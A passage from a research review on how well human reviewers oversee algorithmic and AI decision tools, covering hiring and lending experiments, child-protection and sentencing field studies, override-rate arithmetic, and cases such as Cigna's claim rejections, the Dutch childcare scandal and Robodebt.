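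Participants' stated preferences predicted their choices about equally well with and without an AI, whereas Khan's effect would have made the prediction stronger with one. This is reassuring, but participants barely used the AI's grades, so they could hardly have used them to discriminate more precisely. The effect might still appear in an office where reviewers trust the software's scores.

### Whose interests the reviewer serves

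The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, asking them to think aloud as they chose between applicants. Interviewees tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One, asked about the AI's priorities, replied that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said the decision to favour certain applicants depended on company policy. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

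The interviews covered 13 volunteers, and their accounts may not explain what 1,411 people did. Still, the interviews suggest why knowing about the bias helped so little. Participants could reject any recommendation and could see the grade for gender on the screen. Fitting intentions is the most doubtful of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Only 17% of participants had rated an applicant's gender as irrelevant before making any choices.

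Data literacy might not help here. In this experiment, gender and nationality helped predict performance, which is why the generic AI was more accurate. A recruiter who cared only about her employer's returns would have had more reason to follow the discriminatory system if she understood the data well than if she understood it badly. She needs to know that the law forbids such discrimination even when it is profitable, and her employer has to want her to act on that knowledge. Awareness of stereotypes, which is different from skill with data, may also matter. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI.

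The models combined traits such as age and income, but several interviewees thought that the AI assessed each trait separately, while they themselves could see how the traits fit together. The models looked simpler than they were because the method that produced the on-screen explanations reduced each recommendation to a list of separate grades. As a result, explanations meant to help people judge the AI gave these interviewees a mistaken reason to prefer their own judgement.

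Participants also had little idea of how much they had relied on the AI. Those who reported relying on it more were not significantly more likely to have followed its recommendations. An office will therefore learn little about whether its reviewers think for themselves by asking them.

### What the Joint Research Centre experiment leaves open

The tasks were artificial. Choosing people by how many sums they can do in five minutes is unlike hiring an accountant, so a recruiter's experience was of little use. Participants had no documents to check or people to telephone, so they had only the same facts as the AI, which removed one of the main reasons for having a reviewer.

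The reviewers weren't under time pressure either. The results therefore show that reviewers can leave bias uncorrected even when they aren't rushed, but not whether they would leave more of it uncorrected if they were.

The experiment also lacked a proper comparison group of people without data experience. Only 8% of participants said they rarely or never worked with data, and the researchers did not test anyone's skill with it. The results show that people who are used to working with data can pass on a system's bias, but people who aren't might pass on more.

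EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research team's own summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it, and feedback on 12 decisions would be mostly noise.

### When all the candidates are good enough

In a hiring experiment published in October 2025, people followed biased recommendations far more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview, which left less than 50 seconds per CV.

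To make the main candidates for each job as equal as possible, the researchers had 40 other people rate the work histories and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then added names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student association, to signal race. All the candidates were men. Each participant compared white candidates with candidates from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic).

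The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its bias. In some scenarios it had none, and in others it had a "moderate" bias modelled on tests of real language models. For high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, for example, the moderately biased AI recommended white candidates about 84% of the time. With a "severe" bias, it recommended every white candidate and no others for high-status jobs, and did the opposite for low-status jobs. Some participants saw these biases reversed, with the AI favouring white candidates for low-status jobs.

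Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. This figure is how often most of a person's picks came from the favoured group, not the share of picks that did. The disparity in their choices therefore came from the biased recommendations.

People's choices followed the AI whether its bias matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them. If selective adherence had been the main cause, recommendations that contradicted stereotypes should have had much less influence. The result looks more like general deference. In the Dutch experiment, by contrast, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

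The 90% is not directly comparable with the 55% in the Joint Research Centre experiment, because the two studies measured different things. But there are good reasons to expect more deference in Wilson and colleagues' study. Its candidates were of equal quality, so participants could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The European professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any advice, and the researchers had warned those with the generic AI about its bias. Time pressure may also have contributed, but the American experiment could not measure its effect because every participant had the same four-minute limit.

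This kind of bias is also hard to catch when candidates are equally qualified. Any three would be equally good choices to interview, so no single recommendation is wrong and there are no errors from which to calculate a reviewer's catch rate. The unfairness is only in the pattern of recommendations. Under severe bias, that pattern could be visible within a single scenario because the AI recommended all the candidates from one group and none from the other, yet people mostly followed its recommendations.

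Wilson and colleagues describe this as a limit on autonomy, a person's capacity to act on her own beliefs, values and reasons. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, they call for measures beyond human review, such as funding for impact assessments and rules that also cover unintentional harm. It is debatable how much autonomy a single participant lost. Someone who finds two candidates equally good gives up little by accepting a suggestion. But if she also believes race should not affect who gets an interview, her choices as a whole no longer reflect that belief.

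In exploratory analyses, neither previous experience with hiring or AI nor people's own racial beliefs changed how they responded to the recommendations. Their opinions of the recommendations did, so Wilson and colleagues suggest that AI literacy training is worth investigating. But some people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed the bias in them in certain conditions.

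Taking an implicit association test before screening the CVs, rather than afterwards, raised participants' chance of choosing candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%. In this test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times are supposed to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. The increase was small compared with the effect of the AI's bias, and it may not last, since participants took the test in the same session as the screening.

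### Risk scores in court

Earlier experiments on criminal justice raised the possibility that reviewers use the same score differently for different groups. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked laypeople online to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Only some saw a risk score. Those who did predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. The score also tended to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

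If that happens in a real court, auditing the software will miss the part of the disparity that comes from how people respond to it. Later experiments have not settled how common this is. Wilson and colleagues describe the research as inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had their own preferences, but these influenced their decisions no more with an AI than without one. Neither study used judges or a risk score from a working court, so they do not overturn the 2019 finding. Field studies, such as the child-protection trial in the next section, are a better test of whether professionals respond to scores this way.

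### Doctors and the same advice for two patients

Even when an AI gives the same advice for everyone, it could also widen a disparity if doctors accept that advice more readily for some patients than for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 50 American physicians. Each watched a video of an actor describing chest pain from the same script, but half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman.

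The doctors answered four questions about risk and treatment and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared response. For the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. The doctors did not know that the researchers were studying the patient's race and sex.

Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, an increase of about 18 percentage points for each. Because the advice raised both scores by about the same amount, the gap between the two patients hardly changed, at about 16 points before the advice and 15 after it. The gap favoured the Black woman, the opposite of what an earlier study with the same videos had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

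The study is too small to rule out a moderate difference in how much the advice helped each patient. If the doctors' gains had a standard deviation of 0.8 of a question, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would be about ±11 percentage points. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

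More importantly, the prepared advice was good and did not depend on who the patient was. The experiment found no sign that doctors add bias when they use sound advice, but it did not test whether they would notice if the chatbot recommended weaker treatment for one of the patients. A July 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, cites the study but describes AI's role in reducing physicians' bias as "uncertain".

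### Review that looks fair

People affected by these decisions rarely see how a reviewer reached them. They may know only that a person was involved, and experiments on courts suggest that knowing this is enough to make a procedure look fair.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. An earlier version, described in NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

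People considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer closed that gap, even when the reviewer did very little. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human ones, but viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much like human decisions.

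Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", where token review can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. This supports Green's argument that a promise of oversight can make a bad system look safe. But participants judged decisions about other people, and someone whose own claim has been refused might care more about how long the officer spent on it.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were no better at recognising an unfair system. They knew which AI they were using and how it used gender and nationality, but they still rated the discriminatory system as fair as the other. A council could therefore be refusing one group of tenants twice as often as another even if both claimants and officers say in surveys that the process is fair.

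## Field studies of human review in working institutions

The experiments described so far used invented cases, so mistakes harmed nobody. Field studies follow professionals making decisions with real consequences for people, while working alongside colleagues and dealing with backlogs. But nobody plants errors in a working system, and often nobody knows which decisions were right, so researchers need another way to judge them.

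### Child protection in Colorado

The strongest field evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together comes from *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which is unrelated to the legal review with a similar title. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children whom teachers, police officers, doctors and others had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect.

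Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through the new reports and decided which families to investigate, about 30% of them. Someone read the caller's allegation aloud. Then a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. If the family was in the intervention group, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and emphasised the highest score in the household. It showed no score for families in the control group. The team then talked until everyone agreed.

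The score predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The probability was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Most of the score's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. The model did not use race or the new allegation, and staff could look up nearly everything it used. The score came with no recommendation, so strictly speaking staff had nothing to override. They did not have to consult the score, but their notes recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

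Grimon and Mills randomised households instead of individual reports, and a family reported again stayed in its original group. The average child appeared in 2.2 reports during the trial, so if each report had been randomised separately, many control families would eventually have had a score shown on the screen.

The researchers used statewide hospital records in place of the answer key. They combined six measures, including injuries and urgent admissions, into an index of harm and started counting 30 days after the first report.

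| Outcome | Effect of giving staff the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury-related admissions | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions | −13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | −60% | 0.004 |

This is encouraging, but the evidence is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% fall in injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. All six measures moved in the same direction, which supports the result. For 11% of the children in the intervention group, staff tried to see the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about as well as the control group.

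Staff with the tool chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group, and the children whom staff decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards.

The tool's effects on disparities between groups are less certain. Without the tool, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families suffered significantly more harm than other children, and Black children probably did too. With the tool, these gaps were 50–80% smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but Grimon and Mills traced it to an error in how a software command handled their analysis.

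The tool also seemed to change who came under investigation. In the control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were about the same. That would be a large improvement, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The result is a good reason to repeat the trial in a county with a larger Black population.

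### The algorithm without the staff

Both groups of families had human reviewers, so the experiment measured the effect of giving an agency's staff an algorithm. For human oversight, the question that matters is how adding a human reviewer changes the results of using an algorithm. Testing that experimentally would have required a third group in which the algorithm decided alone. State law ruled that out, so Grimon and Mills modelled that group instead.

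The researchers ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation. They then compared this list with what staff had actually done. Where staff and the algorithm agreed, whether to investigate or not, the researchers used the child's real outcome. Where staff investigated a child the algorithm would not have selected, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. Where staff did not investigate a child the algorithm would have selected, the effect of a visit is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of possible benefits.

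Staff with the tool did better than the algorithm for any benefit below one standard deviation of the harm index, and about as well for larger ones. One standard deviation is a very large benefit, about twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children. But the staff's advantage could easily be due to chance.

Working out which children would have been investigated based on the algorithm alone takes fewer assumptions, because it requires only the scores and a cut-off. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it. Staff with the tool investigated children at more similar rates across race, ethnicity, sex and income groups than would have happened under the algorithm alone, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Estimated health disparities were also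 smaller when staff used the tool than under the algorithm alone, but these differences were not statistically significant.

More equal investigation rates are not necessarily fairer, because Hispanic and low-income children in the control group came to more harm, which might justify investigating them more often. Grimon and Mills reply that the algorithm's extra investigations would not have further reduced harm to those children. Their reply relies on the modelled outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of investigation rates.

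The algorithm was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because its designers built it to summarise a family's history for people who would hear the allegation themselves. An agency that automated the decision would have to include the allegation in the software's input, since state law requires an investigation of some kinds of report whatever the family's history. The comparison is therefore good evidence for keeping people in charge of this tool, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of software that uses the whole file.

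### Why it may have worked

The staff had information that the tool lacked, and they were aware of this. Before the trial, they worked through examples such as a child with no history of contact but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, who would get a low score and still need a visit. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised history and did not cover every kind of risk. Asking what the data leave out is a data literacy skill, and here staff needed to apply it to only one tool with one large and obvious gap.

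The tool may also have freed up attention, because without it someone had to piece together a family's history from several records during the meeting. Discussions were no shorter with the tool, but the notes more often mentioned siblings and custody (up 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and what was new or urgent (up 4.3 points, p = 0.039). Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations where the notes recorded some uncertainty, and hardly changed elsewhere.

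About three quarters of the discussions took less than 15 minutes. Even a ten-minute discussion among five people uses 50 minutes of staff time, while the benefits officer has seven minutes. Larger teams seemed to narrow some group disparities more, although the county did not assign people to teams at random.

The trial did not vary any of these features, so it cannot show which of them mattered. But the officer's situation differs on nearly all of them. She works alone, she sees a recommendation before she has read the file, and the software has processed the same documents she has. The laboratory findings on deference also suggest that she would defer more than a team that has just heard the allegation.

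### Two scores for one applicant

Child protection decisions can be compared with hospital records, but university admissions decisions have no similar check because nobody can say which applicants a university should have admitted. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found a way to test reviewers without knowing the right answer.

Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about the same person. In a study at a highly selective American university, researchers built two models to predict applicants' chances of admission. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. Their overall accuracy was about the same. When each model sorted 19,545 applicants from the 2021–22 admissions cycle into ten bands, 73% of the applicants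 landed in different bands, about two bands apart on average.

For each applicant, a virtual coin toss decided which model's score the admissions officers saw next to the application. Applicants should do better when officers see the higher of their two scores if the arbitrary variation between models affects officers' decisions, and the toss should make no difference if officers correct for that variation. Neither score was clearly better, so the researchers were not showing officers a score they knew to be worse, which would have been unethical.

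Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, and it was no clearer among applicants with high scores or in any demographic group.

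Lee and colleagues correctly conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible because only 4% of applicants get in. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.07 points, a lucky coin toss would have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The null result also has two possible explanations that the experiment cannot separate. Officers may have read the scores sensibly and discounted small differences, or they may have barely looked at them. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models had learned to predict whom this university admits, so the rates would have risen with the score even if every officer had ignored it.

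If officers ignored the scores, they were not reviewing the algorithm, and the result is weak evidence of whether they would catch a bad recommendation. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the officers were overseeing the algorithm. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and it never used a cut-off. A benefits office that puts "refuse" at the top of the screen should not expect its staff to ignore the recommendation in the same way.

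Their review of earlier field research includes more direct evidence of reviewers catching errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare hotline staff who sometimes saw scores that misstated the risk. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff judgement in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%. The Colorado trial later found a similar pattern, also by comparing staff with a hypothetical algorithm.

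### Judges who make exceptions

The evidence from courts is less reassuring. In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state recommended an alternative, such as probation, for those with the lowest scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

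The score's recommendations still influenced judges, even though judges rejected most of its recommendations for leniency. Defendants just below the low-risk cut-off were otherwise very similar to those just above it, but they were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Judges made more exceptions for young defendants. With the same score and guideline sentence, defendants under 23 were 6–7 percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison. This looks deliberate, since youth adds heavily to the risk score because young people reoffend more, while courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that if judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by about 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It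 actually rose by 4.

Letting a high-risk 20-year-old go home is a mistake by the tool's standard, but under the law it may be exactly the kind of decision a judge is there to make. Nobody can calculate a wrongful override rate for these judges without first deciding what sentencing is meant to achieve. The officer's overrides raise the same problem if the council wants her to consider hardship and the software only predicts fraud.

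The racial differences in sentencing are harder to defend as mercy. Among defendants with higher scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants jail or prison than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant difference among low-risk defendants, but Yi-Jen Ho's separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions did. According to *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, an undated Tulane University press release, judges who received a recommendation for leniency gave Black defendants about 6% fewer alternatives to jail than similar white defendants.

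The risk score did not detectably change racial disparities in sentencing across the state, though a moderate increase in sentence length remains possible. But in the courts that responded to the score most, sentences for Black defendants grew about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

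In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. They add that strict adherence to it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. By using their discretion, judges therefore protected young people but gave up some of the leniency the state had hoped for.

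### A disparity that no single judge creates

Group disparities can grow even when individual reviewers treat the groups more or less alike, as happened in Kentucky. Judges setting bail there already received a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. After June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to demand money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The prediction stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, before and after the change.

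Decisions not to require money bail rose by about half in low- and moderate-risk cases. Since judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, Albright suggests that they followed the recommendation because it let them share the blame with the legislature if someone they released committed a violent crime. Judges can have this motive without believing the recommendation, and training in how to read a risk score would not affect it.

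The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, the two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, low- and moderate-risk white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it than Black defendants in the same range, and the gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

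Most of the racial difference in how often judges followed the recommendation came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

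In a made-up example, two benefits offices receive only recommendations to pay. In the first, 90 claimants belong to group A and 10 to group B, and officers follow 80% of the recommendations. In the second, each group has 50 claimants, and officers follow 60%. No officer treats the groups differently, yet overall, 102 of 140 claimants in group A get paid (73%), compared with 38 of 60 in group B (63%).

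An audit of any one officer would find nothing wrong, and a course on unconscious bias would address the wrong problem. An analyst who sees totals for the whole organisation could find the gap, and the remedy would be to ask why the second office trusts the software less. Its officers may have good reasons, such as the software making more mistakes in their district.

These court studies compare similar groups of defendants and do not randomise who gets a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2023) reports a trial that did. In randomly chosen cases, a judge deciding on pretrial release received scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool. The researchers believe this was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

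According to Lee and colleagues, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the decisions or on the defendants' later behavior. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. One judge's response is a poor basis for predicting how hundreds of others will respond, especially since judges in Kentucky responded so differently to the same recommendation. As in Colorado, a person decided every case in both groups, so the trial tested the value of the tool, not of having a judge.

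### What an override rate can hide

Organisations seldom run trials, but many can count how often their staff override the software. These rates vary widely. Virginia's judges rejected 56% of recommendations for an alternative to jail, while Catalan prison staff change 3.2% of their reoffending tool's assessments. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article, describes American immigration officers who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that they may lack the independence to do so.

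A very low rate often appears in arguments as proof that staff rubber-stamp whatever the computer produces. Suppliers can quote the same rate as proof that the computer is nearly always right. It proves neither. For an error rate *e*, catch rate *c* and wrongful override rate *w*, the override rate is

*c* × *e* + *w* × (1 − *e*)

Very different offices can produce the same total. All three of these invented ones have an override rate of 3.2%.

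| | Software's error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 3% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Poor software, deferential staff | 20% | 12% | 1% | 18.4% |
| Middling software, overrides at random | 10% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 12.6% |

In the last office, review makes the software's decisions worse. A manager who sees only the 3.2% cannot tell which office is hers. A target for overrides would not help either, because staff could meet it by changing files at random.

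High override rates are just as ambiguous. Staff may be catching the software's mistakes, stubbornly rejecting good recommendations, or pursuing a goal the software doesn't account for, as the Virginia judges did with young defendants.

Agreement also doesn't prove influence, because an officer may reach the same answer as the software without looking at its recommendation. As in the laboratory, measuring influence requires comparing decisions made with and without the recommendation. The council could hide it on a random sample of files, much as the Colorado trial hid scores, or look for a cut-off like Virginia's. If hiding the recommendation changes few of an officer's decisions, she is not deferring much, whatever her override rate.

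### Outcomes that separate deference from a good tool

Judging whether reviewers are right to defer requires data on how cases turned out, as well as how often reviewers defer. Even then, comparing cases where they followed a recommendation with cases where they overrode it can mislead. In Ho's Virginia data, about 14% of defendants reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative to jail, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes in the Tulane University press release that following the tool reduces reoffending.

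The same figures would appear if the judges were good at their jobs and rejected the recommendation mainly for defendants who showed signs of trouble that the score had missed. Those defendants would reoffend more often because the judges had correctly picked out people at higher risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that judges' departures tracked the risk of reoffending, as measured by an alternative score they built, but that score could not include what a judge notices in the courtroom. Without random assignment, the two percentages do not show whether the judges or the recommendations were right.

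Some outcomes are also never observed. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released, and a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals looks correct in the council's records. An office that checks its decisions against its own files will therefore find wrongful payments much more easily than wrongful refusals. The Colorado researchers avoided this problem by using hospital records of injuries, which exist whether or not social workers visited the child. They found no significant effect of the tool on outcomes that depend on the child protection system itself, such as new reports and removals from home.

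A benefits office has no equivalent of hospital records, but it could create an answer key by having experienced staff decide a random sample of files again, with plenty of time and without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision. If the software errs on 10% of files, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 errors. If reviewers had caught 24% of those errors, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish careful staff from deferential ones.

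A council that wants to know whether its officers correct mistakes equally well for everyone has to recheck several thousand files. With 50 errors in each of two groups, the shares that officers caught would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before the difference stood out from chance. The council also needs a record of what the software recommended and what the officer decided in each case. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a system's logs may be too short, since some appeals will still be undecided when the council is free to delete the logs.

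## Case reports, surveys and interviews on pressure, skill and agency

Trials and experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors. Inquiries, interviews and company records are better at showing how a review became a formality, who could have stopped a bad decision, and how the job changes after months of checking a machine's work. They don't reliably show how common such failures are, because inquiries are usually held only after something has gone wrong.

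### Review in name only

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. Software called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, a Cigna doctor signed the rejection. The doctors could sign in batches, without opening any patient's file. According to internal records, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

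That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. Reviewing them would have taken 35,000 hours at the benefits officer's seven minutes per file. Each doctor had the formal power to refuse but would have had to open the file to find a reason. Patients could appeal, though Cigna had estimated that only about 5% would.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was not AI but a simple sorting tool that checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. This reply has some force, because a doctor has little to judge if the rule is sound and only the codes matter, and the reporting did not establish how many rejections were wrong. But if the doctor has little to judge, the signature adds only the appearance of a medical decision.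 Customers in California filed a class action against Cigna in July 2023.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

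An official who gets a high score without reasons can only search the file for something wrong, such as a missing signature. When officials found a fault, however small, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. The authority also suspected families as groups. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on its harsh treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped while investigating one childminding agency.

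In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in a memo that it had treated parents in that investigation wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The scandal had harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the risk model was only one cause. A harsh law, harshly applied, caused much of the harm. An official who understood risk scores might have questioned a flag, but that would not have let her reduce the repayment.

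Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the human check. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not explain a difference, software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work.

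Anyone who saw her payslips would notice the mistake. Staff used to check such differences themselves and could ask employers for records. After the government removed that step, it went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week, and it raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

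Robodebt is good evidence that a competent person with a payslip can catch errors that software makes thousands of times. But government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way was probably unlawful. Only people far more senior than any reviewer could have acted on that warning. This fits Green's argument that the most important oversight happens before an agency adopts a system.

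### The moral crumple zone

When a decision goes wrong, the person who signed it is easy to find. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, called this person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, quotes her definition, in which a person in a highly automated system may end up as the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Unlike the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation that built it, at the expense of the person closest to the accident.

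Evidence that someone was in a moral crumple zone has to show both that she took the blame and that she lacked control. A reviewer who had the file, the time and the authority to reject a decision, but approved it without checking, deserves some of the blame. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility (causal power, knowledge and self-control) help to distinguish the two situations. A Cigna doctor with a batch of 50 claims had causal power, and arguably could have gained knowledge by insisting on opening the files. An investigator would need to find out whether her employer would have tolerated that.

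Blame can fall on people other than the reviewer. In the Netherlands, it eventually reached the cabinet. Robodebt had no reviewer to blame, and for years recipients were blamed instead and had to disprove debts they did not owe. So removing the reviewer doesn't necessarily shift responsibility to the people who designed the system.

Reviewers face more risk when their workload grows. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly said that its junior and mid-level software engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. This sensibly puts an expert in charge, but if those engineers produce twice as many changes and the senior engineers' hours stay the same, the senior engineers will have half as much time to review each change and be just as responsible for it.

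### When AI produces more to review

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) summarises early findings by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Berkeley Haas business school, who studied a US technology company with 200 employees from April to December 2025. Ye regularly watched people work on site and conducted more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Counts, she described three ways generative AI had made work more intense. People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, so natural pauses disappeared. They also kept several jobs going at once, reviewing code or sitting in meetings while AI ran in the background.

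Most of them did this without being told to. They described the work as exciting in the moment, but looking back, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye warns that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgement and increase errors over time. Observation and interviews cannot measure whether decisions got worse, although the column in The Straits Times treats "weakened decision-making" as a finding. The researchers also had no similar company without AI for comparison.

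*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

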